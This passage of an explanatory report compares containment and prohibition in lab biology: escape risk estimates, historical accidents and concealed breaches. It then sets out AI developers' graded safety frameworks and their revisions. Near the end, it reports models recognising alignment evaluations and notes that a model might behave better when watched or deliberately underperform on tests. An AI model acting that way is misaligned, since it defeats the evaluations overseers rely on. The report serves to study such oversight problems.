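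These values of *p* give very different answers for the same hundred laboratory-years:

| Basis for the estimate | Yearly chance per laboratory | Chance of an escape in 100 laboratory-years |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security's revised assessment | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| Four infections in select agent laboratories | 0.2% | 18% |
| NIH incident reports, according to Klotz | about 1% to 2% | 63% to 87% |
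| Homeland Security's first assessment | 2.4% | 91% |

The third row follows from Klotz's statement that the NIH data imply a release probability five to ten times higher than the select agent data do. The NIH data are limited, and four of the reports involved tuberculosis, which spreads through the air and may be unusually easy to catch in a laboratory.

In a later calculation, Klotz counted at least 14 laboratories doing this kind of influenza research and estimated a 15.8 per cent chance of an escape over five years. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) repeats this figure and gives the yearly chance per laboratory as 0.003, or 0.3 per cent. The two numbers match only before rounding. A 15.8 per cent chance across 14 laboratories over five years implies about 0.25 per cent per laboratory each year, whereas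 0.3 per cent would give a five-year chance of 19 per cent.

### Weaknesses in the estimates

The 18 per cent estimate is based on only four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the yearly rate per laboratory is about 0.05 to 0.5 per cent, so the chance for ten laboratories over ten years could be anywhere from 5 to 39 per cent.

Klotz and Sylvester acknowledge that their denominator makes *p* too low, because all four infections happened in BSL-3 laboratories but the 292 also included laboratories at BSL-2 and BSL-4. CDC did not give them a breakdown. If the share with BSL-3 laboratories was the same as among registered institutions in 2024, *p* would rise to about 0.25 per cent and the cumulative chance to 22 per cent. The 292 may also have been institutions rather than laboratories, since the federal programme registers institutions. One university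 may have several laboratories, so the chance per laboratory would then be lower.

These rates also may not apply to influenza laboratories. Klotz argues that people make mistakes at much the same rate whatever the organism or biosafety level, so accidents with milder pathogens are a fair guide. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two teams behind the ferret experiments, disagrees. In a 2015 paper that Klotz discusses, Fouchier describes an enhanced BSL-3 laboratory in Rotterdam where only experienced, specially trained staff may enter and people always work in pairs when handling animals. Klotz replies that other institutions described similar training in their reports to NIH and still had infections. He does praise the rule about pairs, which other laboratories' reports rarely mention. Both are probably partly right, since good training should reduce mistakes but nobody has measured by how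 much.

The 2.4 per cent figure is harder to defend as an estimate for these laboratories, because it comes from a model of foot-and-mouth disease in a livestock laboratory that had not yet been built. Foot-and-mouth virus spreads easily on the wind and on vehicles, and a laboratory that keeps infected cattle produces far more virus than one that keeps ferrets.

Klotz and Sylvester wanted this research banned for the time being, but their paper also describes conditions under which it could be done, with a remote site, a permanent technical staff and a period of quarantine after each extended shift. By 2019 Klotz wanted the experiments restricted to special laboratories whose workers could not leave until they were clearly uninfected. The same estimate of risk can therefore support either prohibition or stricter containment, depending on whether anyone is willing to build and staff such a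 laboratory.

### From an escape to an outbreak

Most escapes don't start an outbreak. Many select agents, including the bacteria that cause tularaemia, rarely spread between people. Even a contagious virus often dies out by chance, because the first person infected may meet few people and infect none of them.

Klotz and Sylvester estimate a 1 to 30 per cent chance that a worker infected with one of the influenza viruses would start a pandemic. The range is wide because the chance depends on how contagious the virus is, how the worker travels home and how soon health officials quarantine contacts. Multiplying the highest value by the 91 per cent chance of an escape gives 27 per cent, their headline figure for the whole research effort. Both numbers are worst cases, so the 27 per cent is an extreme and not a forecast.

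Klotz later settled on about 15 per cent by averaging the results of two studies. One was a simulation by Stefano Merler and colleagues. In a passage quoted in the 2014 paper, that study gives a 5 to 15 per cent chance that nobody detects the escape. Klotz treated this figure as the chance that a single release would start a pandemic, so his average is unreliable.

Cohen and colleagues modelled how much routine testing of laboratory staff would help prevent outbreaks. They simulated a community of 1,000 people, 20 of them laboratory workers, and infected one worker with a virus like the original strain of COVID-19. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of 192 combinations of test frequency, test sensitivity and delay before isolation. They defined an outbreak as at least 50 infections within 100 days.

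Without routine testing, an outbreak followed in 42 per cent of the simulations. Weekly testing cut this to 30 per cent with an insensitive test and a two-day delay before isolation, and to 20 per cent with a better test and a one-day delay. Testing five times a week cut it to between 12 and 19 per cent, so weekly testing brought much of the benefit.

These results apply after an infection has already happened, so the overall risk also depends on *p*. With Klotz and Sylvester's value of 0.2 per cent, and assuming that every infected worker leaves the building, the chance of at least one outbreak in 100 laboratory-years is about 8 per cent without testing. Weekly tests, which need no new building, reduce it to between 4 and 6 per cent.

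Routine testing is nevertheless not standard practice. Laboratory managers see it as unnecessary, costly or likely to produce false alarms. The model assumes there are no false alarms, but they could greatly outnumber infections. If a test wrongly flagged one healthy person in 200, testing twenty workers every week would produce about five false alarms a year. A laboratory with a 0.2 per cent annual chance of a real infection would see one about every 500 years. A second test would clear most of the false alarms, but staff might stop taking them seriously. Boston University's high-containment laboratory routinely screened its staff for COVID-19 caught in the community while its scientists experimented on the virus, so such a programme can work, at least for a time.

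### Smallpox, SARS and foot-and-mouth disease

In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker fell ill with the disease in Birmingham, England. She was a photographer at the university's medical school and worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. She died, and her mother caught the disease from her but survived. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through an air duct, but other experts doubted this, and nobody has established the route. Governments later reduced the number of laboratories holding smallpox virus. By the mid-1980s only two officially kept it, one American and one Soviet, so the virus could still escape, but from far fewer sites.

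SARS, a coronavirus that killed nearly 800 people, stopped spreading in July 2003. Within a year it had infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. Manheim and Lewis list the laboratories as BSL-3, BSL-4 and BSL-2 respectively. The Singapore and Taipei infections went no further. In Beijing, two researchers caught the virus from samples that colleagues had not fully inactivated. They passed it to either six or eleven others outside the laboratory (Manheim and Lewis's sources differ), and one researcher's mother died. Health officials stopped the outbreak by tracing and isolating contacts. That was easier with SARS than with influenza or COVID-19, because people with SARS usually become infectious only after they feel ill.

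In the summer of 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on cattle farms near Pirbright in southern England, where a public research institute and a vaccine company shared a site and both worked with the virus. Investigators matched the strain to the site and concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old, damaged drains, and that lorries had then carried contaminated soil onto the roads. Testing staff, which might have caught the Beijing infections, would not have helped here because foot-and-mouth disease hardly ever infects people. The authorities still had to kill livestock and stop exports.

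### Outbreaks of disputed origin

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus began to spread around the world after a twenty-year absence. It was so similar to strains from around 1950 that it could hardly have been evolving in people or animals since then. Manheim and Lewis list the outbreak as an accident but class the type of programme behind it as unclear, and Klotz and Sylvester count it as a laboratory escape. Others think it more likely came from a trial of a live vaccine that had not been weakened enough. If so, people caused the outbreak but no laboratory barrier failed, so it does not belong in an estimate of *p*.

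The dispute over COVID-19 is more basic, because scientists and governments disagree about whether research was involved at all. Advocates of a natural origin point to the many early cases around a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals. Advocates of a laboratory origin point out that an institute in the same city collected and modified related coronaviruses. Neither side has produced decisive evidence, such as an infected animal from the market or a record of the virus in a laboratory before the outbreak. If a laboratory was the source, that single escape would add millions of deaths to the total from known escapes.

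Spain's recent outbreak of African swine fever shows how difficult it is to determine whether an outbreak came from a laboratory, even when investigators can enter the suspected one. In November 2025 the disease, which is harmless to people but kills pigs, was found in wild boar near Barcelona, the first cases in Spain since 1994. A high-containment laboratory that studies the virus, IRTA-CReSA, is nearby. According to Plataforma Tierra, a Spanish farming website, a report from the European Union's reference laboratory raised the possibility that the virus came from a laboratory. Two police forces opened investigations on 5 December, and a court opened its own four days later.

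Genetic evidence so far points away from the IRTA-CReSA laboratory as the source of the outbreak. According to pigua.info's *ASF in Spain*, scientists compared the outbreak virus with 81 samples from the laboratory and found no match. Diari Catalunya's *Ministry report rules out Irta-CReSA as the source of African Swine Fever* presents the government's scientific committee as having cleared the laboratory. In February 2026, however, the committee judged that it was too early to determine the origin. It kept accidental release from a laboratory among four possible scenarios, along with spread from outbreaks elsewhere in Europe, accidental long-distance transport by people, and deliberate introduction. The genetic comparison covered only those 81 samples, so it cannot rule out an unrecorded sample or a different laboratory.

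Police searched IRTA-CReSA for a second time on 1 July 2026. RTVE's *Mossos y Guardia Civil vuelven a registrar el laboratorio del IRTA* (2026) reports that the operation also included a molecular biology centre in Madrid. By the first anniversary of the outbreak, tests had found the virus in about 460 wild boar but in no farmed pigs, and a farmers' union estimated the losses at 1,044 million euros. The inquiry was still open on 27 November, according to Rios Herruzo's *¿De dónde vino la peste porcina?* (2026), and all four explanations remained under consideration.

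## Who breaks the rules, and how they are found out

Laboratory accidents and rule-breaking can each happen without the other. Breaches matter because safeguards only work if people use them, and because someone who has broken a rule has a reason to keep quiet about anything that goes wrong afterwards. The best-known breaches in biology were discovered in many ways, but none through a routine inspection.

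| Breach | Type of rule | How it came to light | Delay | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertified plasmid, San Francisco, 1977 | Containment | A reporter's questions | About 8 months | None from NIH |
| Gene therapy by Martin Cline, 1980 | Containment | Scientists' gossip, then a newspaper | About 3 months | One grant withheld, conditions on others |
| Unreported infection, Texas A&M University, 2006 | Containment | A campaign group's request for records | About 1 year | Suspension and a $1 million fine |
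| Late report by the EcoHealth Alliance, 2019 | Containment | NIH's overdue check | Nearly 2 years | Five-year exclusion from federal funding |
| Toxin kept by the CIA, 1970 | Prohibition | A search during a Senate inquiry | 5 years | None |
| Soviet weapons programme, from 1975 | Prohibition | Defectors | About 15 years | None |
| Anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Prohibition | Émigré press, later local pathologists | Under 1 year to suspicion, 13 to admission | None |
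| Smallpox vials at NIH, found in 2014 | Prohibition | A scientist clearing out a storeroom | About 30 years | None |

### The San Francisco plasmid

In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a German researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, was trying to clone the rat gene for insulin. Under the 1976 guidelines he could use only plasmids that the director of NIH had certified. NIH's advisory committee had so far given only provisional approval to a new and better one, pBR322. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for the American bioethics commission in 1997, Ullrich heard of the approval third-hand by telephone and did not know that it differed from certification. A colleague made the same mistake with the gene for growth hormone.

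Ullrich's laboratory learned on 4 February that NIH had not certified the plasmid, but kept working with it for about another month. William Rutter, who headed the department, then telephoned NIH's deputy director. Rutter later testified that he had wanted "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and cloned the gene again with a certified plasmid. The university announced the success in May without mentioning the breach. Its biosafety committee heard rumours that month, through a technician, but never received a full account. The NIH office in charge of the guidelines apparently did not learn of the breach until September, when a reporter from *Science* called.

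NIH and the university investigated and took no further action. More details came out only because the insulin gene was valuable. In a patent dispute with the drug company Eli Lilly, a federal judge found in 1995 that the researchers had kept DNA from the forbidden experiments and published its sequence as if it had come from the certified plasmid. Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory with Rutter, had approached both Lilly and Genentech within two weeks of becoming certain of the breach. His notes of one call to Genentech include the words "Lay low." The judge declared the patent unenforceable. An appeals court reversed that part of the ruling in 1997, reasoning that a patent examiner would not have cared which plasmid the researchers had used.

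Nobody was in danger, since pBR322 turned out to be safer than the plasmids already certified. NIH certified it in July 1977. But Congress was considering bills to regulate the whole field that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach might have produced a stricter law. The university and NIH therefore both had a reason to keep it quiet.

Soon afterwards, missing paperwork caused a false alarm at Harvard. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, used freedom-of-information law to discover that NIH had no signed agreement on file for Charles Thomas, a biologist who openly called the hazards imaginary. Thomas's grants for recombinant DNA work stopped for five months. Investigators then concluded that he had followed the guidelines and that the paperwork had been misplaced.

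### Cline's patients

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, broke the rules deliberately. He wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by putting working genes into patients' bone marrow cells. He needed permission from the university's human subjects committee and, if he used recombinant DNA, from its biosafety committee. He applied to the human subjects committee in May 1979. To avoid biosafety review, he proposed cutting the DNA into fragments so that it would no longer count as recombinant. Cook-Deegan thinks this made the treatment riskier and less likely to work.

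In July 1980, while the UCLA committee was still undecided, Cline treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy. He used recombinant DNA, although he had told the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not. The committee turned down his proposal the day after he finished because it wanted more experiments on mice first.

Rumours soon spread among blood researchers. When an NIH ethicist phoned Cline to ask about them, he denied them. NIH wrote to the university in September, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. That month, UCLA asked Cline to step down temporarily as head of his division (The Harvard Crimson, 1980).

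NIH withheld $162,283 that would have continued one of Cline's grants, and attached conditions to the others. Cline appealed, complaining that the university's committee was slow and lacked expertise. The Departmental Appeals Board, in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), accepted that these problems might have influenced him but did not accept that they excused him. Cook-Deegan reports that NIH ended several of his grants early, but the board's ruling mentions only one.

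Cline performed the experiments on patients abroad with non-federal money that UCLA administered, although NIH had supported their early phases. NIH could still punish him because UCLA had promised to apply the rules to all its research on people, and because he depended on NIH for other work.

### The Wuhan grant

The EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organisation, passed part of its NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. NIH decided that the project did not need the special review for enhanced pathogens, but required EcoHealth to tell it immediately if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. EcoHealth also had to file a progress report every year.

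The report for the fifth year was due in September 2019, but EcoHealth submitted it in August 2021, according to The Intercept (2023). It described an experiment that, in NIH's view, EcoHealth should have reported immediately. The HHS Office of Inspector General blamed both organisations in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). It found that NIH had given little guidance on the reporting condition and had not followed up on the missing report for nearly two years. EcoHealth denied that the virus had shown enhanced growth and said it had begun uploading the report in July 2019. The auditors found no evidence that it had finished the upload, and did not rule on whether the virus had shown enhanced growth.

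The missing laboratory records were a more serious problem. The Wuhan institute had cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years, but it stopped after the COVID-19 outbreak, when the records mattered most. NIH asked EcoHealth for the records in November 2021 and did not get them. In 2023, HHS barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five. By then the progress report was more than five years past its original deadline.

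### What inspectors find

Select agent laboratories work under the strictest form of containment in American biology, because the rules are law and inspectors can arrive unannounced. Yet the Federal Select Agent Program suspended or revoked no registrations in 2024. One institution began a voluntary plan to correct serious problems, and the program referred another for investigation and a possible fine over its inventory and records. It also notified the FBI of 14 security matters. In two of these, licensed laboratories had misplaced select agents, which were found outside registered rooms or were not listed in the inventory.

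Inspectors usually report quickly. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) issued 164 final reports in 2025, taking 19 days on average, and found two problems that needed immediate action. A 43-day lapse in government funding caused 19 of the 20 late reports. An inspection system can therefore slow down for reasons unrelated to the hazard.

The programme takes the small number of sanctions as a sign that most laboratories comply. It may be right, but a lenient inspector would produce similar figures. Staff and members of the public can also report concerns confidentially. Since 2015 they have made no more than five reports in any year, although nearly 9,000 people have access to select agents. This may be because there is little to report or because people do not trust the confidentiality.

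Campaigners uncovered the breach that led to one of the largest known penalties. In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber for aerosol experiments. The law required the university to report the infection to the government immediately, but it did so only in April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, had asked for its records. The CDC suspended all of the university's select agent research that summer, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

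Reporting is probably worse where the main sanction is the loss of a grant. Klotz (2019), in *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”*, describes past reporting to NIH as sporadic, and expects select agent laboratories to report more fully because the FBI helps to enforce their rules. Some incidents that institutions did report to NIH were poorly investigated. At one university, three people in a laboratory that studied the bacterium that causes Q fever had high levels of antibodies against it. The university did not investigate the cause thoroughly, and decided that they had probably not caught the infection at work. At another, colleagues learned only after a researcher caught a meningococcal infection that he often neglected his protective equipment.

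### The Soviet weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans governments from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It came into force in 1975, and the Soviet Union was one of its three depositary governments. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

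The Soviet leadership expanded its programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that did some real work on drugs and vaccines while hiding research on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Former participants have said that many of them assumed the Americans were cheating too, which was hard to disprove without inspections.

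Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, but they had little proof until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991, and their hosts still denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, defected the same year and described it in detail. Nobody went to prison for the programme, and foreign inspectors have never seen the main military laboratories.

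Secrecy did not make the work safer. Klotz describes a junior scientist at Vector, a Biopreparat institute in Siberia, who caught the deadly Marburg virus in 1990 after breaking the institute's safety rules. When he felt ill, he went home without telling the medical service, and the next day he had ten guests over. He survived, and nobody else fell ill.

### Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Manheim and Lewis put the death toll at more than 100, while a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson could identify 66 deaths. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records.

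Russian émigrés in West Germany published reports within a year, and the American government raised the matter publicly in March 1980. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in that region, so for years many Western scientists, including Meselson, found the meat story plausible. It was discredited only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had secretly kept tissue from the autopsies, and it showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson's team then mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

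In a smaller breach, CIA officials kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, after President Nixon ordered the military in 1970 to destroy its toxin weapons. The agency found and disclosed the toxin in 1975, during a Senate investigation of its activities.

### Forgotten smallpox

The rule on smallpox is simpler than the one on weapons. WHO's member states have agreed that only two laboratories may keep the virus: CDC's in Atlanta and Vector in Russia, which took over the Russian collection from a Moscow institute in 1994. WHO inspects both. Since 2004, anyone who knowingly possesses the virus elsewhere in the United States has faced at least 25 years in prison.

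On 1 July 2014, a Food and Drug Administration scientist clearing out a cold-storage room on NIH's campus in Maryland found six vials labelled as smallpox, dating from between 1946 and 1964. CDC collected them within a week, found live virus in two, and destroyed all six in February 2015 while WHO officials watched. Nobody had hidden the vials. They predated the ban, and inspectors had no reason to visit because there was no smallpox laboratory there.

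Once somebody saw the vials, though, the system worked quickly. It worked quickly again in November 2021, when a worker at a Merck site in Pennsylvania found vials labeled "smallpox" in a freezer. Within days, the CDC established that they contained only the much milder virus used in the vaccine.

### The incentive to hide

Supporters of containment argue that a permitted laboratory has more reason to be honest. It has a licence and grants to lose, and an inspector knows its address. Suppose such a laboratory has had an accident that nobody outside knows about. Let *r* be the cost of reporting it, *h* the cost if the laboratory hides it and someone finds out, and *q* the chance that someone does. The laboratory does better to report if

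*r* < *qh*

When work is permitted, a regulator can interrupt it for perhaps a month if a laboratory reports an accident (*r*), and suspend it for perhaps a year if the laboratory is caught hiding one (*h*). Reporting is then the better choice whenever the chance of discovery (*q*) is above one in twelve. In a forbidden laboratory, reporting an accident reveals the whole operation, so *r* is about as large as *h*, and hiding is better unless discovery is almost certain. The Soviet response to the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak fits this pattern.

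A permit does not guarantee a low *r*. In San Francisco, an honest report might have lost the researchers a patent and led to legislation affecting the whole field. Severe penalties, like those in the 2026 gain-of-function policy, help only if officials treat people who come forward much more leniently than people they catch. Manheim and Lewis note that most known incidents became public only later, often because someone else revealed them.

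A ban on funding can also reduce what officials know without driving anyone underground. For most of the years from 1974 to 1997, the American government would not pay for research on human embryos or in vitro fertilisation. Cook-Deegan found that federally funded scientists largely obeyed, with one suspected breach, but the research moved to private clinics. A congressional advisory agency concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct way to influence the field.

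### The reply from supporters of a ban

A ban can make detection easier because any trace of the forbidden thing is evidence of a breach. In Maryland, a label on a vial was enough to bring in the CDC. In San Francisco, by contrast, cloning insulin was legal, and the only violation was the choice of plasmid. An expert witness proved what had happened 18 years later by comparing the researchers' notebooks with their published sequences.

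This advantage depends on what the ban covers. The smallpox rule forbids having the virus outside two buildings. The weapons convention allows work on dangerous agents for vaccines and other peaceful purposes, so a flask of anthrax isn't proof of a violation by itself. Investigators have to look for evidence that doesn't fit peaceful work. In 1995, United Nations inspectors showed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and Iraq then admitted to producing biological weapons. Those inspectors had unusual powers, which the Security Council had imposed after Iraq lost a war.

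Openly licensed work can also hide covert work. Biopreparat's medical research provided a cover for its buildings, equipment and purchases. According to Alibek, the Soviet Union was producing smallpox as a weapon while it was one of the two approved holders of the virus. A single employee can also misuse licensed work. Manheim and Lewis point out that whoever sent the American anthrax letters of 2001 relied on samples and experience from a research laboratory. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army anthrax researcher, had sent them. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a scientific panel later judged that the genetic evidence alone could not prove the FBI's case. If nobody had been allowed to grow anthrax, anyone growing it would have been much more conspicuous.

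### How much these cases can show

Eight breaches are too few to estimate a breach rate for either strategy, and we know only about those that became public. Cook-Deegan counts two known violations of the recombinant DNA guidelines and none of the earlier voluntary moratorium, which nobody enforced.

The two groups of cases differ in more than the type of rule. Apart from the forgotten vials, the longest delays in the table come from a dictatorship with a secret police, while most of the containment cases come from universities in a country with a free press and a freedom-of-information law. The Soviet Union might have lied about the anthrax accident just as firmly if it had licensed the laboratory. The CIA's toxin is a better test of prohibition because it was kept in an open society. It stayed secret for five years, longer than any of the containment breaches in the table. This somewhat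 supports the claim that bans encourage hiding, though a spy agency is better at keeping secrets than a university.

By contrast, both cases in China involved permitted work. When researchers in Beijing caught SARS in 2004, the government announced the outbreak within about a month and disciplined officials at the responsible institute. After COVID-19 appeared, the Wuhan institute stopped sharing its records. Its funder knew where it was and could cut off its money, but by then the institute stood to lose far more than a grant.

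## Graded safeguards in AI companies and AI law

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework for frontier AI. A safety framework is a developer's own rules for matching a model's safeguards to its dangerous abilities. Anthropic called its grades AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and modelled them loosely on the biosafety levels. By early 2026 another 11 companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

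### From a test to a safeguard

A safety framework covers all of a developer's frontier models. For each new one it works in four steps:

1. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon.
2. It compares the results with a capability threshold that it wrote down beforehand.
3. If the model has reached the threshold, or the developer cannot rule that out, it applies the matching safeguards.
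4. If those safeguards are not ready, it holds the model back.

The thresholds are verbal descriptions, so somebody has to decide which test results satisfy them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist (there may be only a few hundred) to develop a new weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19.

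The original policy put systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, at ASL-1 and the chatbots of 2023 at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that needed much stronger protection. It had a deployment standard against misuse by customers and a security standard against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

### The first use of level 3

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model needed that level, but its policy required the stricter safeguards unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. A forum post from that day, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, cites a *Time* report that evaluators thought the model might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet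 4, a less capable model released the same day, at ASL-2.

Biologists use a similar default when they put an untested relative of a deadly virus in a BSL-4 laboratory. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had also started work on the safeguards in advance, because it expected that one of its next models might need them.

In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) had described four layers of planned protection against misuse:

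- Access controls let vetted customers, such as biologists with a legitimate need, use the model under looser restrictions.
- Classifiers (smaller AI models trained to recognise dangerous content) check requests and answers as they appear, and can stop an answer partway through.
- Slower monitoring scans finished conversations with a cheap model and passes suspicious ones to a better model.
- A response team looks for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and repairs the weakness.

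The company planned to protect the weights by requiring more than one person's approval for access and by planting fake weights that would reveal an intruder who touched them.

Anthropic considers ASL-3 a success because the policy pushed it to build better classifiers at a reasonable cost. That is fairly good evidence that a voluntary grade can make a company build a safeguard it might otherwise have postponed.

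### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

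The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" for each type of harm. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs. Its tests include an alert threshold, set below the dangerous level to give the company time to prepare. When a model reaches a critical level, the company must write a safety case before launching it externally.

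*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. The argument starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. The paper sketches an example that would have to show that the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million. Aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for decades, though critics think they can give false assurance because a bad safety case is hard to tell from a good one.

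OpenAI and Google DeepMind set a threshold for cyberattacks, whereas Anthropic listed them only as under "active assessment" and dropped the reference in 2026. Williams and Freund suspect that Anthropic no longer thought such attacks were likely to be catastrophic. All three companies reserve some freedom to relax their safeguards, or not to adopt them, if competitors operate without them. Each exception is reasonable by itself, but together they mean that one careless developer could give all the others grounds to weaken their rules.

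### Differences from biosafety levels

Unlike biosafety committees, AI developers have to discover the hazard by testing a finished model. The tests can easily miss an ability, because a model often does better with a different prompt or several attempts. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques of this kind, such as letting the model reason step by step.

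Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing these tests does not show that the risk is high, however, so the company supported a large trial in a real laboratory to find out. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

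Unlike a biosafety level, an AI level may also require safeguards that do not exist yet. A RAND study on protecting model weights defines five security levels, the fifth of which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND judged that level "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

Anthropic also writes its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them, and revises them when it wants to. A biosafety committee applies levels that CDC and NIH have defined, and an institution that receives NIH funding cannot change them.

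### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pathogen, an AI model might behave better because someone is measuring it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests what a model chooses to do when it could misbehave.

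Evaluators cannot assume that a model that suspects a test will behave as it otherwise would, although it may, since suspecting a test is weaker than being sure of one. Suppose that evaluators run 1,000 tests and see no misbehaviour. If every run counts, the true rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. If only the 40 runs without any sign of suspicion count, the rate could be as high as 7 per cent. Even those 40 may be less informative than they seem, because a model might suspect a test without mentioning it.

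The finding matters most for thresholds about misaligned systems, which depend on what a model would do when nobody is watching. It matters less for tests of ability, because a model would have to underperform deliberately to mislead the testers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluations "may be more prevalent than we believe".

### The revisions

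Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in less than three years. The judgements in the table apply the same test of learning or drift used for biology.

| Version | Main changes | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three; a wider exception for competition | Mostly drift |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two thresholds for automated AI research instead of one | Clearer and slightly stricter |
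| 2.2, May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Drift |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; regular risk reports and public safety goals | Mostly drift, with some learning |
| 3.1 and 3.2, April 2026 | A clearer threshold for automated research; more power for the company's oversight trust to order outside reviews | Clearer, with stronger oversight |
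| 3.3, May 2026 | A new description of the threshold for novel weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A new baseline for measuring faster AI progress | Partly learning |

Anthropic adopted the six-month interval after a small breach, in which it finished one round of tests three days late. It said the extra time had improved them. What it learned about testing did not make a longer gap between tests safer. In the same revision, Anthropic gave up a safety margin. Its first policy called for tests that would give warning well before a model became dangerous, with enough margin for a sixfold increase in effective computing power, but the company found that it could not make such predictions with confidence.

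Anthropic's May 2025 change to its security standard is the clearest case of drift. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, eight days before Anthropic first had to meet the standard. Insiders had not become less dangerous, so the company probably made the change because it realised that it could not meet the standard as written. It recorded the change publicly, so outsiders could see it and object.

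### The end of the promise to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 policy, which stated that the levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if the company's models outgrew its safeguards. This was a moratorium written in advance, to end once the safeguards were complete.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic gave three reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so it could not make a convincing public case when a model came close to one. The American government had turned away from regulation and towards competitiveness and economic growth. The higher levels required safeguards that might be impossible without collective action. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would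 no longer be able to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to ASL-3 protections, but it has moved security against theft by states to its recommendations for the industry. Those recommendations also replace fixed levels with a "strong argument" for safety, similar to a safety case. A developer can adapt an argument to a model that nobody foresaw, but it is harder for an outsider to notice a weakened argument than a missing item on a list.

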